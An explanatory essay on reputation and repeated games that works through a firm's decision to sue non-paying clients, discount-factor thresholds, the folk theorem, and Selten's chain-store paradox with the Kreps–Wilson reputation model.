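# Reputation, repetition and the choice of dispositions: when it pays to be the kind of agent who does X when Y arises

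## What does it mean to be the kind of agent who does X when Y arises?

In game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, an agent's reputation is what others believe it will do, based on what it has done. Reputation sometimes gives an agent a reason to act against its immediate interest. A union may call a strike that costs its members more than the disputed raise is worth, because it also bargains with other employers and wants them to see that it is willing to strike. This kind of reason seems to depend on the future, since there is little point in building a reputation if nobody will be left to respond to it. Economists study how far that is true, as do the philosophers and decision theorists who study cases with no future interactions.

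Suppose a small firm works for its clients first and bills them afterwards, typically for $2,000. Whenever a client fails to pay, the firm sues. A suit brings in $2,000 on average and costs $3,000 in legal fees and lost working days, so suing leaves the firm $1,000 worse off on average than writing off the debt. The figures are invented, and the example depends only on the suits losing money. If a friend asks the owner why she keeps suing, she could give three answers.

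On these figures, the owner's suit will not pay for itself, and that causes trouble before the case reaches court. Rasmusen (1998), in an analysis of nuisance suits, points out that if a trial would cost a plaintiff more than she can expect to win, she will give up once the other side refuses to settle. The size of the defendant's own legal bill is then irrelevant, because there will be no trial. But Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, observed that plaintiffs generally pay their costs over time. If the owner has already spent $2,500 of her $3,000, the last $500 buys her an expected $2,000. She will go on, and a client who can see that has a reason to settle. So some suits that look like losers on the first day are worth bringing for their own sake. We will assume that the firm has already counted such settlements and still loses $1,000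 a suit.

She could say instead that suing this client will make later clients pay. If that forecast is right, the $1,000 is a kind of investment.

Or she could say that being a firm that sues has already saved her money, because over the years some clients who would have defaulted knew what she was like and paid. This may well be true, and it is easy to confuse with the forecast about later clients. But she keeps the money from those earlier clients whether or not she sues today. Their behaviour is evidence that suing works, which supports the forecast. It is much more contested whether having profited from the policy also gives her a separate reason to bear the cost of suing now.

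### Five terms

Suing this client over this invoice is an *act*, a single choice. "Sue whenever a client does not pay" is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a response to every situation that might arise, including those that never do. There are far more policies than acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each round offers a player only two actions, yet five rounds give each player over two billion strategies, according to Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*. Someone who sees the firm sue once therefore learns little about its policy. The firm might sue over every unpaid invoice, only over debts above $1,500, or only when the owner is in a bad mood.

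A *disposition* is a lasting trait that makes an agent follow a policy when the relevant situation arises. For example, an agent might have a temper or a horror of being cheated. Adopting a policy isn't enough to give her the disposition, because she can adopt it in January and lose her nerve in March.

*Reputation* here means what clients believe the firm will do, inferred from what it has done. Some writers use the word for the record itself. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Bargaining with Reputations*, Rosenthal and Landau use it for a single quantity that summarises a player's earlier behaviour. An agent can have a disposition without the reputation for it, like a furious owner in her first week of business. An agent can also have the reputation without the disposition. *Predatory Patent Litigation* models a company that makes its money by asserting low-quality patents, and in the model's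 only equilibrium the company occasionally forfeits its reputation for suing and then rebuilds it. Rasmusen draws a related distinction between models in which a seller makes good products to keep its good name and models in which the seller has shown that it would make them even if bad products brought no penalty.

A *commitment* is an arrangement, made in advance, that removes or penalises the option of not doing X. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer irrevocably bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he really would refuse to go above $16,000, and a seller who knows about the bet can only accept that price or lose the sale. Schelling also noticed a weakness: the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.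 The firm's equivalent would be a contract that hands every unpaid invoice to a lawyer whom the owner cannot call off.

### The principle

When a response leaves an agent worse off now, making it for the sake of reputation is worthwhile only if the agent expects others to treat it later according to what it did. Schelling made essentially this point about threats, saying that nobody can stake a reputation on one unless there is continuity between the present issue and later ones.

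The moment at which a client decides whether to pay has to recur. People often say, more loosely, that the agent must expect Y to arise again, but if the firm's reputation works perfectly, no client ever defaults again, and the suit was still worth its cost. The statement contains four conditions, and the reason disappears if any one of them fails.

The most obvious factor is recurrence. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Galanter divided litigants into repeat players, such as insurance companies, and one-shotters, such as the victim of a car accident. A repeat player has a bargaining reputation to protect, so it can more easily convince an opponent that it will stick to its position. Schelling had already observed that a private citizen cannot threaten to sue as effectively as an insurance company, which conspicuously needs to keep up its reputation for later accidents.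 It is less certain how much this matters in real courts. *A Classic at 25*, a later commentary on Galanter's article, held that nobody had yet shown repeat play to be important to litigation, so the contrast between insurer and citizen is better taken as an illustration of the logic than as a finding.

Later clients must also observe what the firm did. Schelling noted that a party can pledge its reputation only if the audience knows both the initial demand and the final outcome. If a firm sues publicly and then settles privately for a tenth of the debt, its clients may draw no conclusion or a false one. Galanter assumed that settlements set no precedent, but he added that this assumption is weaker where claimants' lawyers form a community and share information, as he had heard they did in car-injury cases. When the same two parties will bargain again, each is the other's audience and stands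 firm to protect its reputation with the other.

Clients must also take the suit as a sign of what the firm will do to them. Rasmusen calls it the great problem of reputation to explain why past behaviour should be any guide to future behaviour. If everyone in town knows that the owner sued her former brother-in-law out of spite, other clients learn nothing from the suit about how she will treat them. A change of owner can also break the link between past and future behaviour. Clear rules strengthen that link, because a client who sees a loophole in the policy will expect the owner to use it to avoid paying a lawyer.

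Finally, the agent must give the future enough weight. To compare next period's gains with today's, economists multiply them by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects both impatience and the chance that there is no next period. Galanter gives the example of the homeless alcoholic, whom he calls the most common repeat player of all. Such people come before the courts repeatedly but get almost none of the repeat player's advantages, because they have too few resources to plan for the long run. Similarly, a firm that cannot meet this month's payroll may be unable to spend $1,000 on impressing future clients, even if it is certain to have them.

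These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even when all of them hold, the suit is a mistake if the later payments it secures come to less than $1,000. How many later payments are needed to justify the suit depends on the cost, the gain and the discount factor.

The principle refers to what the agent expects because she has to choose before she knows how things will turn out. Suppose the owner expects ten more years of trade, sues, and loses the business to a flood the following month. She spent the money for nothing, but she had a good reason to spend it. Now suppose she plans to retire after this client, lets the debt go, and then has to work for five more years among people who have heard that she is soft. She was unlucky, but she did not necessarily reason badly. She doesn't need to be certain about the future either, since a one-in-three chance of staying in business counts for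 a third as much as certainty would.

### Two claims to keep apart from it

A disposition can bring benefits even without repetition, if other people can detect it before it has ever shown itself in action. This is consistent with the principle, which concerns whether a particular costly act is worth performing for the sake of reputation. A first client who meets the owner and sees that she is vindictive may pay for that reason alone. In Schelling's example, a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Galanter also allowed that a one-shotter may profit from an image of irrationality that a repeat player could not keep up. What such cases imply about situations that will never recur is a separate and harder question.

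Plenty of people seem to value their good name for its own sake, not only as a means, and the principle is compatible with this. Schelling himself lists loss of "personal prestige" beside loss of bargaining reputation as something that might hold a buyer to his word. If the owner would feel humiliated at letting a debtor off, dropping the suit would hurt her today, apart from any effect on later clients. Avoiding that humiliation is a gain from this suit, and might even make the suit worthwhile in the sense of her first answer. The principle covers only the part of her reason that depends on how others will treat her later, and it doesn't specify how large that part is in actual people.

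### Threats and promises

A policy of suing deters only those who have heard of it, so the firm has to convey it as a threat. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defines a threat as an assertion that one will do something if the other party behaves in a certain way, even though one would manifestly prefer not to do it if that happened. If the suits made money, announcing them would be only what he calls a warning, because the firm would be truthfully stating what it will want to do anyway. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, uses "threat" more widely, for any pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes. Schelling's narrower sense matters here because it covers only the cases in which the threatener has a motive to back down.

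The firm does not want to sue, either before the default or after it, but it does want to be bound to sue. The threat deters the client only if he believes it, and the more certain the suit is, the less likely the firm is to have to bring it. Schelling argued that, to be believed, the firm must rearrange or display its incentives so that the client can see it would go through with the threat. It can make retreat impossible, or pass the decision to someone with a motive to carry on, such as the lawyer it cannot call off. It can also make retreat more expensive than fulfilment, which is how reputation works. If dropping one suit would lead later clients to withhold more than $1,000 in total, then dropping it costs more than bringing it, and the present client can work this out. If the loss were smaller, the firm would prefer to drop the suit, and the threat would fail. Schelling and Slantchev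 both reject the common assumption that the suit must hurt the client more than it hurts the firm.

Promises raise the same difficulty as threats. Schelling preferred to define a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as he chooses, rather than as one he welcomes. An agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. He therefore counted a corporation's "right" to be sued as a real privilege, because nobody would lend to the corporation without it. The firm's clients have made promises of this kind, but enforcing them costs more than they are worth, so the law makes them credible only with the help of the firm's reputation. The firm must also promise not to sue those who pay. If it sued everybody, paying would protect no one, and the threat would give clients no reason to pay.

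Repeated dealings can support a promise as well as a threat, when each side sees that cheating once would lose it many later agreements. Where an agreement would otherwise be a single exchange, Schelling suggested dividing it into a series of smaller ones. Two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can take turns making small gifts, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. The firm could likewise bill by the week and stop work at the first missed payment.

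But nothing follows the last instalment or the last client. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, it no longer deters, and only the commitment remains as a motive to carry it out. For most of the firm's life, its reputation with later clients is that commitment. Suppose the owner is about to retire, with no successor, and her final client does not pay. Suing him will cost her $1,000 and won't change how anyone treats her. If her reason for suing was the effect on later clients, what should she do about the last one, and what should she do if she had only ever had one client?

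## How much future is needed before a reputation is worth its cost?

A firm can earn back the cost of a lawsuit only if it has more clients after the current one. Hundreds would probably be enough, and a little algebra gives the minimum number.

### The threshold

Suppose the client who has not paid is also broke. Suing him costs the firm $3,000 and recovers nothing, so this is a harder case than the average suit in the earlier example. We count in thousands of dollars and call the cost of resisting c, so c = 3.

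A reputation for resisting saves the firm an amount g each time a later client decides whether to pay. Here g = 2, in thousands of dollars, because a client will pay his $2,000 if he knows that the firm sues, but will keep the money if he knows that it backs down, and the firm will then write off the debt.

Let L be the chance that such an occasion arises in any given month, and q the chance that the client has learned by then what the firm did today. If he has not, he will act the same way whatever the firm did, so today's suit gains the firm nothing from him. On average, then, suing today adds q × L × g to the firm's income in each later month.

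Later income counts for less than income today. If d is the discount factor, next month's gain has weight d, the gain of the month after has weight d², and so on. The weights d + d² + d³ + … add up to d/(1 − d), so resisting pays if

c ≤ q × L × g × d/(1 − d)

which is the same as

d ≥ c/(c + q × L × g).

If a client comes every month and always knows the firm's record, q and L are both 1, and d must be at least 0.6. If only half of the clients know the record, d must be at least 0.75. If a client also comes only one month in five, the threshold rises to about 0.94.

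All three thresholds come from the same requirement, which is that the firm must expect one and a half payments, worth $3,000, from later clients who know its record. The factor d/(1 − d) is the number of later months, after discounting. It comes to 1.5 months when d is 0.6, 3 months when d is 0.75 and 15 months when d is about 0.94, and each is just long enough to meet the requirement. In the earlier example, where the average suit lost only $1,000, half a payment would be enough, and the thresholds would fall to about 0.33, 0.5 and 0.83.

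If the firm expects no further occasions, L is zero. The right side of the first inequality is then also zero, so no suit that costs anything is worth bringing for the sake of reputation. The same is true if nobody learns of the suit (q is zero) or if the firm gives the future no weight (d is zero). Because the terms multiply, several moderately low values can reduce the right side as much as one very low value.

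### Forgetful and stubborn clients

We have assumed that a single concession ends the deterrent for good, but real clients may forget it. If q and L are 1 and clients forget a concession after two months, backing down today loses the firm only two payments, and suing is worthwhile only if d is at least about 0.82. If they forget after one month, suing isn't worthwhile at any discount factor, because the firm would spend $3,000 to protect a single $2,000 payment.

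The owner could also let this client off and restore her reputation by suing the next one. She would save $3,000 this month. Next month she would lose a $2,000 payment, because the next client has heard that she backed down, and then spend $3,000 to sue. Delay is attractive only if $3,000 is greater than d × $5,000, which means that d is below 0.6, the same threshold as before.

We have also assumed that every client who knows the firm's record pays. Suppose instead that one in five defaults anyway. The firm has to sue those clients too to keep its reputation, so its average gain per client falls from $2,000 to $1,000, and the threshold for d rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If two in five default, the average gain is zero, and the policy isn't worthwhile however patient the firm is.

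Clients who have heard nothing about the firm cause the same trouble if they tend not to pay. The inequality is exact only if they do pay, so the firm never has to sue them. If the uninformed half of the clients defaulted, the firm would spend more on suing them than it gained from the other half, however long it stayed in business. Whether uninformed clients pay probably matters more than the exact value of d.

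### What goes into the discount factor

If a firm could earn 10 per cent a year on its money and has a 20 per cent chance of closing each year, its annual discount factor is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. In theory, it makes no difference how much of the discount comes from impatience and how much from the risk of closing. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) note that an infinitely repeated game with discounted payoffs is equivalent to one that ends at random. Experimenters rely on this equivalence because they cannot run an endless game in a laboratory. Usually, each round has a known chance of being followed by another, a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, trace to a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan. If that chance is 0.75, the average number of rounds still to come is always three.

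Rasmusen points out that if the chance of ending is always the same, a game that has already lasted a long time looks the same as it did at the start. If the players know instead that the game must end by a certain date, the time left shrinks towards zero and they can reason back from that date, which leads to very different results.

A discount factor also means little until we know the length of the period. A factor of 0.6 a year is about 0.96 a month. If two firms both have a yearly factor of 0.6, because they are equally patient and equally likely to survive, the one with a new client every month is well above the 0.6 threshold, while the one with a new client every year only just reaches it. This is another reason to split a large agreement into instalments, as Schelling advised, because the parties then meet more often.

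Finally, the calculation takes d as given. A suit that might bankrupt the firm would itself lower d, so that case needs a different calculation.

### When both sides can cheat

The usual labels for a player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are T (temptation) for betraying a partner who cooperates, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both betray, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a partner who betrays. We will use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

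Now suppose the same two people play indefinitely and both follow the *grim trigger*: cooperate until somebody betrays, and from then on betray for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A player who betrays gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

which for these payoffs is 2/4, or 0.5. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per round. As Rasmusen remarks about a similar example, only extremely impatient players would find betrayal much of a temptation.

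This is the firm's inequality again. By cooperating, a player gives up T − R now, the extra payoff from temptation, and preserves a gain of R − P in each later round. The partner is there every round and always notices when she is cheated, so L and q are both 1, and c/(c + g) becomes (T − R)/(T − P). Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available, so no milder strategy can keep both players cooperating below this threshold.

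The grim trigger is also credible. If your partner is going to betray you for ever, your best response is to betray her too. *Tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is less credible. If one of two tit-for-tat players betrays once, they take turns betraying each other from then on. They average 2.5 per round instead of 3, so a patient victim would rather overlook the first offence. Rasmusen concludes that tit-for-tat is almost never a credible strategy for players who do not discount the future. Like the suing firm, the victim does worse by carrying out the punishment than by letting the matter drop.

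The sucker's payoff, S, does not appear in the threshold because we have assumed that each player is certain the other follows the grim trigger. A player with doubts has to consider what happens if she cooperates alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a stricter test, in which cooperation must still be the better choice when the other player is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to betray every time. For our payoffs, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The higher the discount factor, the less confident a player needs to be that her partner will cooperate. She must be certain at a discount factor of exactly 0.5, but at 0.9 a 6 per cent chance is enough.

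Sellers who promise good products face a similar calculation. In Rasmusen's version of a model by the economists Klein and Leffler, a firm can make a good product at some cost or a worthless one at no cost. Buyers discover the quality only after they have paid, and they never return to a firm that has cheated them. The firm stays honest only if its price is at least 1 + r times the cost of making the good product, where r is the interest rate per period. If the product costs $100 to make and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the price must be at least $110. At that price, cheating once has the same present value as earning $10 in every period by staying honest. The premium gives the firm a reason to protect its reputation, because a firm that charged only $100 would have no future profit to lose by cheating.

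### The folk theorem

A discount factor high enough to sustain cooperation also allows many other equilibria. A set of strategies is an *equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing hers while the others keep theirs. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the only equilibrium is for both players to betray in every round if the discount factor is below one half. At one half, many other equilibria appear at once.

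The general result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. If a game goes on indefinitely and the players are patient enough, then any average payoffs they could reach through some pattern of play are the result of some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold her down to. With our numbers, a player can always secure 1 by betraying. Two patient players might therefore average 3 each by cooperating. But one might also average 4 and the other 1.5, if they alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which the second player lets the first betray her. She accepts this because refusing would bring her only 1.

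To prove the theorem, one has to explain why anyone would carry out the punishments, which usually hurt the punisher too. Rasmusen mentions that in 1988 the Swiss authorities were ready to block a Soviet bond issue that would have benefited both sides, and that the Soviet Union paid off a 70-year-old tsarist debt to dissuade them. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, each player keeps the other's payoff low for a fixed number of rounds after any departure from the agreed pattern, and then both return to it. With three or more players, the proof generally relies on rewarding those who have carried out a punishment.

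*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extends the result to games in which everyone sees only outcomes that depend partly on chance, not each other's actions. Its central condition is, roughly, that a departure by one player must not produce the same pattern of outcomes as a departure by another. If the profits of a partnership fall in the same way whichever partner is lazy, nobody can tell whom to punish. The partners can eventually identify the lazy one from a long enough record if the patterns differ. Reputation can therefore still work with an imperfect record, provided that the record lets players tell who departed and the players are patient.

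The theorem is much less useful for predicting what people will do, because it allows so many equilibria. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Tirole, who called this "an embarrassment of riches". Rasmusen argues that in an infinitely repeated game it is meaningless to claim that some behaviour arises in equilibrium, because almost any behaviour does. In his product-quality game, a firm that switches erratically between good and bad products can be in equilibrium. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, betraying in every round remains an equilibrium no matter how patient the players are.

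The suing firm has the same problem. Suppose every client expects the firm to write off bad debts and regards any past suit as a fluke. Suing then gains the firm nothing, so it stops, and the clients turn out to be right. This can happen at any discount factor. The inequality doesn't cover this case because we assumed that clients who know of a suit respond to it. If d is above the threshold, a reputation for suing *can* pay for itself, but whether it does depends on what the clients believe.

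### Which situations count as the same?

How often an event recurs depends on how broadly it is described. No two unpaid invoices are exactly alike, but events that fit the description "somebody treats the firm badly" happen all the time. The principle still has content, because the owner can't justify or condemn a suit just by choosing a suitable description. The relevant future events are the later decisions that will change because people have learned what she did, and which decisions those are depends on what people infer from it.

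Suppose a flood damages a business owner's office and her landlord refuses to pay for repairs. She is about to move to a hilltop, so she will never have another dispute about a flood. But if she sues, clients who hear about it may conclude that she would sue them too. Her response to a unique event would then affect how people treat her in situations that recur.

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that when a state breaks a treaty, other states have reason to revise their expectations only about agreements whose costs fluctuate for similar reasons and which the state values no more than the one it broke. They therefore reject the common view that a state has a single reputation, which any breach damages everywhere. A state that abandons a valuable treaty when costs rise would presumably have abandoned a less valuable one under the same pressure,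 but abandoning a less valuable treaty doesn't imply that it would abandon a more valuable one. Their analogy is hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails at elementary tasks. If he is a stranger, you may also decide against letting him look after your house while you are abroad, but if he has worked for you reliably since he was a child, you conclude only that he can't program.

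The same reasoning applies to the firm. If legal fees do not depend on the size of the debt, a client who owes $2,000 and sees the firm sue over $200 can infer that it would very probably sue him too. He learns much less from a suit over $50,000, because most firms would sue over that.

In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' domestic choices also shape what others expect of them in international crises, to the extent that the potential losses are similar and the domestic issue is salient. Their evidence includes experiments in which people judged leaders with different records.

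In the inequality, q has to be the chance that a later party hears of the response and thinks it bears on his own case. Widening the class of situations raises L because more occasions count, but it usually lowers q because the added occasions are less similar. Suppose that in a given month the firm has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a client in the same trade as the defaulter, a 40 per cent chance of meeting some other client, and a 50 per cent chance of a dispute with someone else, such as a supplier. The suit influences 90 per cent of the first group, 30 per cent of the other clients and 2 per cent of everyone else. If $2,000 is at stake each time and c is still 3, the thresholds are as follows.

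| Later occasions counted | L | Average q | Lowest d at which suing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in the same trade | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| All clients | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Clients and everybody else | 1 | 0.22 | 0.87 |

Counting the other clients strengthens the case for suing considerably, but counting suppliers and the rest adds almost nothing. An easy mistake is to widen the class without lowering q. If the owner counted every dispute but still assumed that 90 per cent of people would be impressed, she would put the threshold at about 0.63 and bring suits that lose her money. Some people who hear of the suit may also decide to hire a less litigious firm, and their lost business counts against the suit.

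Adding relationships can also fail to help because the temptation may grow along with the future at stake. Cole and Kehoe (1994), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits*, study a government that borrows to fund a project and can still save at the market rate of interest after a default. Once it has enough money in hand, it no longer needs its lenders, so the wish to keep a good name with them cannot make it repay. They then add a second, identical group of lenders and assume that a default on either group ends lending by both. The government still defaults, because it can default on both groups at once, which doubles both its gain and its loss.

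The result is different if default also spoils a relationship whose benefits never run out, such as the ongoing labour relationship in their model. Fear of losing that relationship can support a large amount of borrowing, although the model also has equilibria in which nobody connects the two relationships and nobody lends. A firm that takes on twice as many clients, but must also bring twice as many suits to keep its reputation, is in the same position as the government with two groups of lenders. Its costs and gains both double, so the discount factor it needs stays the same.

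## What happens when everyone knows which occasion is the last?

The thresholds above assume that there is no fixed end, but many dealings have an end that both sides can foresee, such as the expiry of a lease or an owner's retirement. There is a short argument that the lack of a future on the last occasion ruins reputation from the start, even though most of the series is still to come.

### Twenty towns

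In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one potential rival, and the rivals decide in turn whether to open a competing shop. If a rival enters, the store can share the market peacefully or fight by cutting its prices. The payoffs in each town are as follows.

| What happens in the town | Rival gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
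| Rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Rival enters, store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

Everyone knows these payoffs and that there are 20 towns, and everyone sees every earlier move. The store wants the largest total payoff and does not discount later towns. Selten offered the story as a convenient way to describe the game and warned against reading it as a model of a real industry.

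*Backward induction* solves a game by settling the last move first and reasoning back to the start. If the rival in town 20 enters, the store gets 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, and it has no later rival to deter, so it shares. The rival can work this out, so it enters. In town 19, fighting would be worth the loss only if it kept the last rival out, but that rival will enter whatever happens. The store therefore shares there too, and rival 19 enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 rivals enter, the store never fights, and it earns 20 × 2 = 40.

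The argument works equally well for 2,000 towns. It also rules out a second equilibrium of the one-town game, in which the rival stays out because the store plans to fight. The plan costs the store nothing as long as the rival stays out, but if the rival did enter, the store would prefer to share, so it would not carry out the threat.

Selten compared this result with a deterrence strategy, in which the store fights any rival that enters one of the first 17 towns but shares the market in the last three. If the first 17 rivals believe it will fight, they stay out, and the store earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter and the store fights them all, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, slightly more than the 40 it would earn by sharing all 20 towns.

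Selten found no mistake in the induction but concluded that well-informed players would not follow it. He called this conflict between sound reasoning and plausible behaviour the chain-store paradox. To explain it, he proposed that people make decisions at three levels: routine, where they rely on experience of roughly similar cases; imagination, where they picture how each option might turn out; and explicit reasoning. The levels can give different answers, and people choose between those answers by routine. A manager could therefore understand every step of the proof and still fight the first rival.

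That may well be how managers behave, but it doesn't show whether a manager who fights is reasoning well, or whether a rival who understands the proof should fear him. The induction also has an odd implication for the rivals. Even if the store has fought in each of the first 17 towns, which should never happen under the theory, rival 18 must still be completely confident that the store will share the market.

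### Should a rival be so sure?

Rosenthal objected to that confidence in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). Suppose you can take a sum of money or leave the decision to a sensible stranger. She can then give you a million dollars and herself one dollar, or leave you both with nothing. By backward induction, you should trust her unless you can take at least a million yourself. Most of the people Rosenthal asked would have settled for less.

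He argued that they were right to be cautious, and that players should assign probabilities to every later move, as they would to the weather. The other player might make a mistake, decide that a full analysis is not worth the trouble, or have a different idea of what is rational. The game as described might also simplify a real situation that is too complicated to model.

Small doubts of this kind can grow as one reasons backwards. Rosenthal considered a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. A player who continues loses one unit if the other stops immediately afterwards, but gains if the other continues. By backward induction, both should stop at the first opportunity. Suppose instead that a player chooses the better option with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoffs, up to a maximum of 1. The last player then stops with a probability of 90 per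 cent. Because she might continue, the player before her has less to gain by stopping, and stops with a probability of 78 per cent. One step earlier, the probability of stopping is about 64 per cent, and if the game is long enough, players near its start are certain to continue.

Rosenthal expected a similar effect to keep most rivals out of the 20 towns, but he only sketched the argument, and the analogy seems weaker than he suggested. In his game, continuing changes what the players can win next, whereas a fight in town 19 doesn't change the payoffs in town 20. If rivals' doubts depended only on differences in payoffs, rival 20 would be equally doubtful whether or not the store had just fought, so the store would still gain nothing by fighting. The argument works only if rivals who have seen one fight think another is more likely, and it needs a reason why they would.

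### A store that might enjoy fighting

Kreps and Wilson (1982) supplied a reason in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. In their model, the store's rivals are unsure what it wants. A player's *type* is a hidden characteristic, and the other players assign a probability to each type it could be. The store has two possible types. A weak store loses by fighting, as in the original game, while a strong store gains, perhaps because its costs are low or its manager likes being tough. Their payoffs for each town are as follows.

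| What happens in the town | Rival | Weak store | Strong store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Rival enters, store gives in | b | 0 | −1 |
| Rival enters, store fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here a is greater than 1, and b is between 0 and 1. If we subtract 2 from the store's payoffs in Selten's game and 1 from the rival's, then halve the results, we get the first two columns with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. A rival who enters expects a payoff of b minus the chance of a fight, so b is the highest chance of a fight that she will tolerate.

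Let p be the probability that rivals currently assign to the store's being strong, which might start at 1/10. They revise p by Bayes' rule, which says how much evidence should change a belief. The strong store always fights, so after a fight the new p is the old p divided by the overall probability of a fight. If both types were certain to fight, that probability was 1 and rivals learn nothing. If the weak store was likely to give in, a fight is strong evidence that the store is strong. Giving in proves that the store is weak, so from then on p is 0, backward induction applies, and every remaining rival enters.

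What the players do depends only on p and on n, the number of towns left including the present one. Kreps and Wilson found the following equilibrium:

- A rival stays out if p is greater than bⁿ and enters if it is less. If the two are equal, she stays out with probability 1/a.
- A strong store fights every rival who enters.
- A weak store gives in if this is the last town. In an earlier town, it is certain to fight if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise, it fights with a probability just low enough that a fight raises p to bⁿ⁻¹. That probability is (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p/((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹).

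Near the end, when p is low, a weak store has to choose at random whether to fight. If it always fought, rivals would learn nothing from a fight, p would stay too low to keep the next rival out, and fighting would be pointless. If it never fought, a single fight would convince every rival that it was strong, so it would gain by fighting.

### The last three towns

Suppose p starts at 1/10, with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. This table shows what happens as the end approaches if the store fights everyone who enters.

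| Towns left | Belief that the store is strong | Rival's choice | Weak store, if a rival enters | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | Stays out | Certain to fight | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/10 | Stays out | Fights with probability 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/10 | Enters | Fights with probability 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | Stays out with probability 2/3 | Fights with probability 1/3 | 1/2 |
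| 1 | 1/2 | Stays out with probability 2/3 | Gives in | – |

With five or more towns left, rivals stay out even though they are 90 per cent sure that the store is weak. They expect even a weak store to fight, because giving in would cost it more in later towns than fighting costs now. With four left, a weak store might give in, but the overall chance of a fight is still 80 per cent. Rivals stay out whenever that chance is above 50 per cent, so they stay out here too.

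With three left, the overall chance of a fight falls to 40 per cent, so the rival enters. Of that 40 per cent, 10 percentage points are the chance that the store is strong. The other 30 are the 90 per cent chance that it is weak, multiplied by the one-in-three chance that a weak store fights. If the store fights her, p rises to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4.

The fight costs a weak store 1 and has a two-thirds chance of keeping the next rival out, which would be worth 1.5. The expected gain is also 1, so the store is indifferent between fighting and giving in. The same calculation applies when two towns are left. If the next-to-last rival stays out, however, the store cannot improve its reputation, so the belief stays at 1/4 and the last rival enters.

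A weak store almost always ends up giving in. It avoids this only if it fights in town 18, rival 19 enters, it fights again, and rival 20 stays out. The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 2.5 per cent. Even so, it has kept 17 towns to itself without a fight. Its expected total payoff is 17 × 1.5 = 25.5, which is 91 in the payoffs of the original game, the same as Selten's deterrence strategy yields.

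### How long the end phase lasts

The point at which rivals start to enter depends on p and b but not on the number of towns. A rival enters only if the overall chance of a fight is at most b, so if the store does fight, Bayes' rule multiplies p by at least 1/b. This can happen only a limited number of times, because p can never exceed 1. When b is 0.5, each such fight at least doubles p, and if p starts at 1/10 it can double only three times.

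The next table shows how many towns at the end of the series are open to entry.

| Initial belief that the store is strong | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 9 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 | 19 | 61 |

With b = 0.5 and a belief of 1 in 1,000, rivals stay out as long as at least ten towns are left. With exactly ten left, a rival that entered would face about a 51 per cent chance of a fight, which is just enough to keep it out. With eleven or more left, a fight would be certain. The last nine towns, which are open to entry, make up almost half of a series of 20 but less than one per cent of a series of 1,000. As the series grows, the store's average payoff per town therefore approaches a for any initial belief above zero. If the initial belief is zero, the average is 0 for a series of any length.

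But the doubt must be large enough for the number of towns. If b is 0.8 and the initial belief is 1 in 1,000, all 20 towns in a 20-town series fall within the end phase. The first rival enters, and a weak store fights her with a probability of only about 7 per cent and expects to get no more than it would by giving in everywhere.

Impatience can also remove the incentive to fight. Kreps and Wilson found that a weak store gives in to the first rival who enters if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1). This matches the earlier threshold of c/(c + g), because a fight costs 1 and each rival who stays out is worth a. For Selten's payoffs, the threshold is 0.4. Above it, most rivals again stay out if the series is long enough.

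### Does the answer depend on the choice of doubt?

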